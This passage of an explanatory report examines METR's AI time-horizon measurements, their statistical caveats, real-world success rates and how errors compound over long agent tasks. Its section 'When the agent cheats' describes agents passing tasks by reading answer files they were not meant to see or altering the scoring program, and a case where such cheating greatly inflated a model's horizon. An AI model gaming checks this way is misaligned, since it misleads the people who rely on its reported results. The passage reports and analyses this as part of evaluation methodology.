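METR fitted about ten other curves to Opus 4.6's results, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. The 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. For recent models, most of the alternatives gave a lower 50% horizon and a higher 80% horizon than METR's usual method. On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its calculation. A leftover penalty on steep slopes had flattened every curve slightly, and removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

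Errors in the human times have a similar effect. Random errors cancel out less well for an agent near the top of the range. METR estimates that 80% of individual baselines are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. In any collection of noisy measurements, the largest values are more likely to be too high than too low, so the tasks that look longest are probably somewhat shorter than METR thinks. By one very uncertain calculation, correcting for this would lower the best agents' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. METR couldn't rule out a reduction in the 50% horizons anywhere from zero to 60%.

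METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of this. About 15% of its tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that difference comes from a handful of RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found the scores believable because the model is generally good at that type of optimization problem.

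### When the agent cheats

A run can also pass without the agent doing the work. For example, the agent may find the expected answer in a file it was not supposed to read, or alter the scoring program. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and human reviewers decide how to score the ones it flags.

The reviewers can count a cheating run as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. Suppose an agent makes ten runs on 16-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in four, failing honestly in three and cheating in three. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 57% if the reviewers leave them out, and 70% if they count as successes. With the slope worked out above for Mythos Preview, those rates correspond to 50% horizons of about 10, 22 and 44 hours, so the choice changes the horizon by a factor of more than four.

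METR encountered an extreme case of this in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust. Two of them are also well beyond the length of the longest task in its collection, so they depend on extending the curve to lengths at which there were no tasks.

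The best treatment depends on what the figure is for. Someone who wants finished work should count cheating as failure, because a faked result is useless to them. Leaving out the runs where the agent cheated assumes it would otherwise have succeeded on those tasks as often as it did elsewhere, which is probably too generous if it cheats mainly when it's stuck. Counting those runs as passes measures how good the agent is at satisfying the scoring program rather than what work it can do.

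### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same distance, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The logistic curve also treats every doubling alike. If two agents' curves have the same slope and one agent has twice the other's horizon, its odds of success are higher by the same factor on every task, whether the horizons are in minutes or hours.

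Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight-line relation between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all 26 AI systems. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes comes from this curve. An agent that can handle 2-minute tasks needs only a little more ability to handle 30-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

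They give the example of one system with a horizon of 4 minutes and another with a horizon of 15 minutes. These are nearly two doublings apart on METR's scale. But their success rates are close at every task length from 15 seconds to 16 hours, so someone using both would notice less difference than they'd expect from the horizons.

The flexible curve also predicted results better. Nguyen and Fithian hid some families of tasks, fitted the competing curves to the rest, and scored the predictions for the hidden tasks in 12 ways. The flexible curve beat the shared-slope logistic curve, which had done best in METR's own comparison, on all 12. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly those from around the time of GPT-4. For some of these, the new horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems,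 so the correction changes the most recent figures little.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also calculated an ability score for each system that isn't tied to human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of the systems' relative abilities, while some of its figures are wrong if read as minutes of human work.

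### The November 2026 figures

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information for the main figures from the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update includes longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgment, and models did worse than people on the open-ended ones.

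A doubling time of 3.6 months means that horizons grow about tenfold in a year. The 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025 implies growth by a factor of about 3.4 per year. The earlier version of METR's chart showed a doubling every four months, or eightfold growth per year, so the latest figure is a modest change. It would be hasty to call this an acceleration, given how much the choice of tasks affects the result.

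If the one-week horizon is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person about 40 hours. If its success curve has the same slope as Mythos Preview's, its 80% horizon would be a little under 8 hours, or about one working day. An employer who needs the agent to succeed four times out of five would need to plan around day-long tasks.

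The new figure isn't directly comparable with the 16 hours for Mythos Preview, because the tasks have changed and 16 hours was only a lower bound. When METR last enlarged its task collection, in January 2026, it recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The values changed but generally stayed within the earlier confidence intervals (METR, 2026). Comparing two agents is safest when both horizons come from the same version of the collection.

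Kwa and colleagues also extrapolated the trend, and originally expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon that started at 40 hours and doubled every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in a little over seven months, which would be well before 2028. But this assumes that each doubling is as hard as the last. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight line that holds up to 30 hours should continue for longer tasks. If there is another flat stretch between a week and a month, horizons could grow rapidly with little improvement in the agents. If the line gets steeper there, the same improvement would produce much slower growth.

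## Checking a time horizon against real work

A one-week horizon describes how an agent does on METR's tasks. Someone who wants to give the agent other work has to check whether that work is in a similar domain, how much background knowledge it needs, how messy it is, and who decides whether the result is good enough. Any of these can make the agent's horizon on that work much shorter than the published one.

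### Domain

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, chosen because they had public scores for many leading models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. Where a benchmark had separate scores for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard ones, the study fitted METR's usual logistic curve. On multiple-choice questions, it also allowed for lucky guesses.

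Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to calculate both a horizon and a slope. METR therefore assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce the published score. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 5-, 20- and 80-minute tasks. A model that scores 62% would have a horizon of about 40 minutes, or 34 minutes if the true slope were 1.2. For a model that scores 95%, the same two slopes give horizons of 16 hours and 4 hours. METR warns that the method can be very inaccurate when the horizon is far from the typical length of the benchmark's tasks.

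In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software tasks, mathematics contests and science questions, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. On visual computer use, where an agent operates websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. They grew at a similar rate but were about two years behind, which is consistent with the size of the gap. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 21 to 27 months at four months per doubling.

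The OSWorld paper, which introduced a computer-use benchmark, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Clicking probably isn't the whole explanation, because agents also did poorly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure instead of a picture of it. METR has little data on computer use, and the ratio may have changed since 2025. Still, an office manager who wants an agent to fill in forms on a supplier's website shouldn't rely on a horizon measured on programming tasks.

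### Work where length hardly matters

A horizon is useful only if longer tasks are harder for the agent. METR found that this is barely true for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is a poor measure of how much work the model can do.

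METR suspects that a question about a long video doesn't take more steps to answer than one about a short video. The extra footage might be irrelevant, so the researchers also ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video matters for the answer. Success hardly depended on the length of the relevant footage either.

A task's price can also be a poor guide. In SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model did not correlate significantly with price, even though one would expect expensive jobs to take longer and be harder. As of its January 2026 note, METR had no explanation for this.

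METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if most models' slopes are below 0.25. At that slope, an agent that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks would still succeed on about 48% of four-hour ones. If task length predicts success this weakly in someone's own work, the agent's plain success rate is a better measure than a horizon.

### Context and messiness

The relevant human time for a workplace task is how long a newcomer would take. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as experienced employees, as METR's contractors did, a job that takes an experienced employee 30 minutes could count as 2.5 to 9 hours on METR's scale.

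Converting the time doesn't account for how messy the task is. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that it may be unclear what needs doing, and that goals can change as people work. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure such differences by defining 16 "messiness factors", features that tend to make real work harder than a test, such as costly mistakes and changing surroundings. They gave a messiness score to every task that takes people at least a minute. For example, moving a live customer database to a new system is messier than converting a copy of the same data, because customers keep changing their records and a mistake could lose some of those records.

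Witkin emphasizes that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks. These models were from early 2025 or before, so the figure is out of date. It also doesn't isolate the effect of messiness, since messier tasks may be longer. A fair comparison would match messy and tidy tasks that take people the same time.

### Who judges the result

METR has also found that agents do worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. A test might check that a program produces the right output. A reviewer would also care whether colleagues can understand the code, whether it fits the rest of the project and whether it solves the customer's actual problem.

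Even a modest rejection rate can shorten an agent's time horizon a lot. If reviewers reject a quarter of the solutions that pass the tests, regardless of task length, a 50% horizon of 16 hours falls to about 7 hours for an agent with the slope of 0.59 worked out for Mythos Preview. The agent no longer has an 80% horizon, because reviewers accept at most 75% of its work even on the shortest tasks.

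The difference may be partly due to AI companies training models extensively on tasks that a program can score. METR acknowledges in its January note that this training makes it very hard to build automatically scored tasks that don't overestimate how well agents do in the real world.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues therefore includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of these evaluations useful. It also reports that Opus 5.5 and other new models reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar".

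These results seem to conflict, but the bar might be lower than usefulness, or the claim that none was useful might not cover the newest models' designs. Both descriptions come from a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage, so "useful" may not be METR's own word. The reported change over the year suggests that agents are getting better at designing evaluations, and the summary doesn't show that they can't help.

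In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This may be the same test that METR used in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, since METR (2026) lists a set of rated conceptual arguments among that evaluation's five tasks. Testers can compare a model's judgments with the existing ratings, but those ratings are also judgments.

### Success rates at OpenAI and Google

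OpenAI's internal data can be used to check time horizons against work that researchers actually wanted done. The table gives OpenAI's estimated success rates for March and October 2026, with rough horizons below them. Each horizon comes from a logistic curve through that month's two success rates, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale.

| | March | October |
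|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are much less certain because they lie far below two hours, where the two success rates provide no direct evidence. If agents had completed 32% instead of 35% of the longer tasks in October, the calculated 80% horizon would be 28 minutes.

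The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes. The exact match is partly luck, because he adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. He puts Google's at about 9 minutes, based on similar data the company published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. By his calculation, benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, which would make them about 9 hours and 6 hours.

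Naam concludes that charts based on METR's data badly mislead people about what agents can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. But he infers his benchmark figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, using the rule of thumb that every five points doubles the 80% horizon. If the index puts a model five points too high, half of the apparent gap disappears.

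### How much of the gap remains

The two sides of Naam's comparison may also measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, whereas OpenAI described task length in its September report as the time a skilled researcher would need. If OpenAI meant a researcher who already knows the project, METR would count the same task as much longer. Naam mentions this problem and says experts may be up to ten times faster, but he considers that difference too small to explain the gap.

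But it could explain most of the gap. Dividing his factor of 33 by ten leaves 3.3. Using the range of 5 to 18 times that Kwa and colleagues found leaves a factor of about 2 to 7 for OpenAI and about 2 to 8 for Google. This correction is very uncertain, since it comes from five issues in one code repository, but it's still a better guess than assuming an hour means the same thing in both sets of data.

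A change in the mix of tasks can also raise the success rate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing software for running models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of job and raised the share of monitoring from 20% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

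The change could also go the other way, because people tend to give a better agent harder work. The success rate could then stay steady even if the agent had improved a lot. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need to run its March and October agents on the same tasks.

It is harder to decide whether to count failures caused by unclear requests. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to "clean up" some experimental results, and it deletes measurements the researcher wanted to keep. Leaving this failure out makes sense for a comparison with METR's well-defined tasks, as Naam's adjustment is meant to do. But a manager deciding how much work to delegate should count it, unless the company plans to teach its staff to write clearer requests.

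After these corrections, agents probably still do worse on real work than on METR's tasks, but the size of the gap, 33 or 41 times, is much less certain. OpenAI also reports worse results on employees' tasks than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. Naam's figures are a good reason not to plan a day of unsupervised work around a benchmark horizon. They are weaker evidence about how fast agents are improving, especially because the calculated 50% and 80% horizons grew at such different rates.

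### Witkin's objections

Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing from METR's chart about whether AI will soon replace many workers. He argues that METR should have made the results on its messier tasks the headline, since METR considers those tasks more like real work.

METR's January note, by one of the original analysis's main authors, answers much of this criticism without naming Witkin. The author agrees that the tasks differ from real work and that people read too much precision into the horizons. He considers the long-run growth rate more important than any single model's horizon, and says the team did only as much work as it needed to establish a reasonably robust trend. This is a good defence of the trend on METR's tasks, but it gives employers little reason to trust a particular horizon for their own work.

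Witkin also worries that models had already seen the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, METR's main set, have public solutions. Of the 35 task families he could identify in the original analysis, 11 had public solutions and another 10 contained public tasks. He concludes that nearly two thirds of the HCAST tasks carry some risk of prior exposure. But leaving out METR's public tasks had little effect on most models' horizons, with Opus 4.6 the main exception. Prior exposure is therefore unlikely to explain most of the trend, though it could matter a lot for an individual model.

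He objects to the human times because METR recruited contractors mainly through its employees' networks and paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work. But METR also offered bonuses that could weaken this incentive. Someone who earned $80 an hour on a task that took people four hours on average would get an extra $160 for succeeding and another $320 for being the fastest. Spending an extra hour would earn them $80 but could cost them the $320. People with no chance of being the fastest would still have a reason to work slowly.

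A METR author says the team had to make judgment calls about how long tasks take humans, and that consistency mattered most. Consistent errors don't change the growth rate, so Witkin's criticism of these estimates is much stronger against individual horizons than against the trend.

### Marcus's objections

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the excitement over Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon in May 2026. He argued that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that METR's chart covers only software tasks. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly.

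METR's author had already made similar points in January. He wrote that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. He also warned that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude, and put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Marcus and METR therefore agree on what the figure measures, and Marcus mainly objects to the conclusions other people draw from it.

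Marcus also suspects that much of the recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters and programs that check the model's work, rather than from better language models. The source of the progress matters for predicting how long it will last, but much less for choosing an agent, since the tools come with the model.

People disagree more about the future. Marcus likens extending the trend to expecting a baby to keep doubling its weight every few months. METR's author also calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects of that length involve other people. But he thinks there is a good argument that horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, because a system that could do everything people can would have no limit on task length.

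### A small trial

The most direct check is to give the agent tasks from an employer's own past work. These should be tasks that someone might really delegate, including unclear ones, and the person who normally reviews such work should judge the results. Comparing the results with METR's time horizon also requires an estimate of how long each task would take a skilled newcomer.

Suppose an employer tries 20 unrelated tasks that would each take a newcomer about four hours, and the agent succeeds on eight. If the agent's published horizon is 40 hours, with a slope of 0.59, its expected success rate on these tasks is about 88%. The observed rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 64%, so the published horizon doesn't apply to this work.

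Twenty tasks are too few to give a precise replacement estimate. If the slope is still 0.59, the agent's 50% horizon on this work could be anywhere from about 45 minutes to 8 hours. Knowing that the agent fails on more than a third of four-hour tasks may be enough for the decision at hand.

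## Counting the agent's actions

A tester who can't find newcomers to time can still count the agent's actions from the run's log. For the count to be useful, the tester has to choose a unit, find the fewest units that would complete the task, count how many the run used, and report both numbers.

Suppose an expert completes the headphone purchase from Wang, Bai and colleagues' example in eight browser actions, and an agent completes it in 23. The tester could report "at most 8 browser actions required, from an expert's demonstration; 23 used, in a successful run". The report says "at most" because a demonstration gives only an upper bound on the number of actions required.

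### Choosing a unit

Suppose an agent has to run ten shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. It can send them one at a time and read each result, request all ten in a single turn, or put them in a script and run the script.

| How the agent runs the commands | Commands | Tool calls | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten calls in one turn | 10 | 10 | 1 |
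| One script | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The best unit depends on the purpose. Commands are the fairest basis for comparing agents, since an agent that puts many commands in one script would otherwise seem to do shorter tasks. Tool calls matter to someone who has to approve each one. Turns measure how often the agent could see a result and change course. If the third command in a ten-command script fails, the other seven may run before the agent finds out.

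One line of code can rename a thousand files, so a tester who counts commands has to state whether that is one action or a thousand.

The number of steps an agent takes per turn can also affect whether it succeeds. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a fixed number of simple steps and varied how many went into each turn. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B tended to do worse with few steps per turn, while Google's Gemma3 12B did best with either very few or very many. Two tests with the same number of steps may therefore not be equally hard.

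### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent gets each action right with probability p, whatever happened before, and can't repair a mistake. Its chance of getting two actions right is p × p, and its chance of getting n right is pⁿ. To find the length at which it succeeds half the time, set pⁿ to 0.5 and take logarithms:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

This is the constant hazard from the section on time horizons, with actions in place of human time. Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the 80% length.

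| Reliability per action | 50% length | 80% length |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 actions | 2 actions |
| 99% | 69 actions | 22 actions |
| 99.9% | 693 actions | 223 actions |
| 99.99% | 6,931 actions | 2,231 actions |

Raising an agent's accuracy on single actions from 99% to 99.9% makes its 50% length ten times longer, but adds only 0.9 percentage points to its score on a test of single actions. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing while the length of task a model can complete is still growing fast.

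A reliability figure also needs a unit, such as per token or per action. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) calculates that a model that gets 99.99% of tokens right has about a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. If each action takes ten tokens, the 10,000 tokens are 1,000 actions, and the model gets about 99.9% of its actions right. Someone who mistook the per-token figure for a per-action one would expect the agent to last ten times as long as it does.

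### When the agent repairs its mistakes

The rule assumes that any mistake makes the task fail. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its actions right and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Then only one action in a thousand leaves an unrepaired mistake, so the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 actions to about 693, not counting the repairs. The repairs add actions, so a careful agent can use more actions than a careless one on the same task.

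Agents find mistakes more easily when something outside the model reveals them, such as a failed test or an error message. Chen and colleagues report that models correcting their reasoning without such help don't reliably improve it, and sometimes make it worse. In one comparison they describe, GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and corrected 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model answered 94% correctly but corrected only 16.7% of its errors, perhaps because its few mistakes were deeper. If an agent with 99% reliability repaired 16.7% of its mistakes, its 50% length would rise only from 69 to 83 actions.

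An agent can also go back to a point before the mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves the agent's context and its environment together, so the agent can return to an earlier state while keeping information from the failed attempt. Agents succeeded more often with this software than with the other methods tested. But it only works in an environment the software controls, so it can restore a deleted file in the agent's workspace but can't unsend an email.

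### When errors lead to more errors

The rule also assumes that an agent is as reliable after a mistake as before it. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task so simple that even small models could do a single step. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the words to look up), so the model only had to carry out the steps.

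All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even for the best model in this experiment, Qwen3 32B, the chance of a run with no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. If it had been 99% reliable on every turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

To find out why the models got worse, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, the models did worse than at the start, which the researchers attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect of errors "self-conditioning" and suggest that it happens because models learn in training to continue text in the way it has gone so far. Larger models did better with long histories, but errors in the history still affected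 them.

Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, didn't have this problem. The Qwen3 thinking models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing older turns from the context helped models that don't think first. This is safe in this task because the model needs only the latest total, but removing an agent's early turns may also remove its instructions.

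Sinha and colleagues then tested how many steps thinking models could carry out in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the compounding rule held, GPT-5 would have made about one error per 10,000 steps. These figures measure work rather than depth, since a model could in principle add many of the numbers at once.

Keeping a running total is very different from real work. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. In one failure, an agent on a shopping site kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These judgments are subjective, and repeated mistakes might share a cause rather than each causing the next.

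Even a simple step has parts that fail at different rates. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a task in which the model does some processing at every step and also writes down a counter and reads it back. Adding blocks of text to the context harmed the counter far more than the processing. An agent could therefore do each piece of work correctly and still lose track of which step it is on.

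### Lengthening ordinary tasks

Wang, Bai and colleagues studied how agents cope with more ordinary tasks as those tasks get longer. They collected more than 3,100 runs by models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families on over 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

They lengthened the tasks in a way that raises the intrinsic horizon, *H*\*, the fewest effective actions that suffice. For operating systems and databases, they inserted steps that no agent could skip. Each extension typically added one or two permission checks to an operating-system task, or two or three filtering operations to a database task. For websites and robots, they joined separate tasks together:

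*H*\*(joined task) = *H*\*₁ + *H*\*₂ + … + *H*\*ₖ + ε

Here k is the number of tasks, and ε is the extra work of switching between them and checking earlier results. For example, a robot that has stacked some cubes may need to check that it didn't knock over a cylinder. A task made up of two purchases that take eight actions each would have an *H*\* of 16 plus any such checks.

In all four areas, success fell sharply after a few extensions. It collapsed very early on website tasks and declined steeply from the start on robot tasks, but held up for longer on operating-system and database tasks. This seems to contradict Wang, Bai and colleagues' remark that web agents can remain robust at step counts where robot agents fail.

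The likely explanation is that the remark is about actions, while their charts count subtasks. An extra purchase in a website task might add eight actions, whereas an extra movement in a robot task might add one or two. A web agent that fails at two subtasks could therefore have handled more actions than a robot agent that fails at three. Plotting success against *H*\* would settle this, but the charts don't do that.

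Joining tasks lowers the success rate even when the added length causes no new difficulty. If an agent completes a single website task 60% of the time, it should complete three unrelated ones in a row about 22% of the time (0.6³ = 0.216). Only a rate below 22% would suggest that the length itself is causing trouble. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) calls this shortfall the "compositionality gap", an existing term. A tester can measure it by running the agent on each part separately, multiplying the success rates, and comparing the result with the success rate on the joined task.

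Wang, Bai and colleagues do find signs of such trouble in the failed runs. As tasks got longer, planning mistakes and lost information became more common causes of failure. One agent filtered a shop's listings for new products but, after a lot of browsing, put a refurbished one in the cart. An AI model assigned most of these causes, and its labels matched a human annotator's well on a sample of 40 runs.

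### The Tower of Hanoi

A task can take a huge number of actions but require almost no decisions. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can't go on top of a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the count. But the player only has to alternate between moving the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cycle and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk.

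*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. Their accuracy on that puzzle began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take at least 127 and 255 moves. Giving the models the solution method hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had serious limits in following logical steps.

Lawsen objected that the test penalised models for not writing out very long answers. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows only 12 or 13 disks, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study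 had no solution.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles and the disputed river-crossing puzzles from their revised analysis, but kept their main conclusion. They showed that models usually made their first illegal or wrong move long before they reached their output limit. That first error came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten disks.

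Output limits therefore can't explain most of the failures, as Lawsen partly concedes. But Lawsen is right that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Models almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, yet failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The number of actions also depends on the rules of the test, since an agent that can write and run code could solve the 15-disk version of Tower of Hanoi with one tool call.

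The sudden collapse isn't strong evidence of a failure to reason either. The table shows the compounding rule's predictions for a model whose reliability per move never changes.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically zero | 2% |

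A model that gets each move right 99% of the time solves most five-disk puzzles but almost no eight-disk ones, even though it is no worse at any individual move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the explanation that small random errors accumulate. It describes models that received an explicit method for a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled labels, which ruled out memorised solutions. Their accuracy fell in the way this explanation predicts.

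The constant rate is only an approximation. It implies that the first mistake comes at about the same move however many disks there are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 moves before its first mistake with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with twelve.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine types of puzzle and again found sharp drops in success, often of more than 50%, once the puzzles passed a certain size. They see the abruptness as a sign that the models rely on brittle shortcuts. However, the table shows that a steady error rate would produce a similar drop on the Tower of Hanoi. The models date from 2025, so the sizes at which models fail have probably changed since then.

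### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Under the compounding rule, an agent would have an even chance of finishing without a mistake only if it made about one mistake in 1.5 million moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that makes roughly one mistake in a thousand moves.

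The model made each move of the puzzle in a separate call. Each call included the method, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. Every call started with a fresh context, so no long history built up that could cause mistakes.

For each move, the software collected at least three answers and continued until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were often wrong. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right one wins with probability:

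P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

Here k is the required lead. When k is 3 and p is 99.9%, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 99.9%. If p is 99%, the wrong answer wins about once in a million moves, and that chance falls to 34%.

The system made no mistakes, but it needed more than three million model calls, over three times the number of moves. The researchers supplied the method and decided how to divide the task, so the result is evidence of reliable execution but not of planning.

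Voting has also helped with tool use. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model working through the MD5 fingerprint algorithm in 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. If each call were 99% reliable and mistakes could not be repaired, the model would have a 14% chance of finishing. Sampling several answers to each small calculation and comparing them made the arithmetic more reliable.

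### A few hard actions

Voting works only if the model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. On other tasks, a model may keep making the same mistake.

Pushkin and Abbé found this in Checkers Jumping, another of Shojaee and colleagues' puzzles. Two rows of pieces have to swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes 168 moves with 12 pieces on each side. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If the model is right 40% of the time and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer has only a 23% chance of winning, according to the formula. Splitting the task into single steps and voting on each one therefore ran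 into trouble on this puzzle, although it had succeeded on one with over a million moves.

An agent's average reliability per action hides differences in how hard the actions are, and these differences affect how often it completes the task. Suppose a task requires 100 actions and the agent's average reliability is 99%. If every action is equally hard, the agent completes the task 37% of the time. If 98 actions never fail and the other two each fail half the time, it succeeds 25% of the time. If one action always fails and the rest never do, it never succeeds.

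Pushkin and Abbé dealt with the hard moves by having the model look eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, since a wrong move often leads to an obvious problem later. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces on each side (195 moves), and the newer GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 pieces on each side (323 moves). The hard moves differed from model to model, so combining votes from several models might also help.

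A tester can look for hard actions by comparing where failed runs first go wrong. If these first mistakes are scattered across different actions, the agent will probably do better on a shorter task. If they keep happening at the same action, shortening the task won't help unless it removes that action.

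## Finding how much of the work must happen in sequence

An action count doesn't show how many of the actions must happen in sequence. A thousand people could each solve one of the thousand maths problems in METR's example, and many agents could each search part of the text in a ten-million-word needle-in-a-haystack test. In METR's debugging example, though, nobody can start on a fault until an earlier repair has revealed it.

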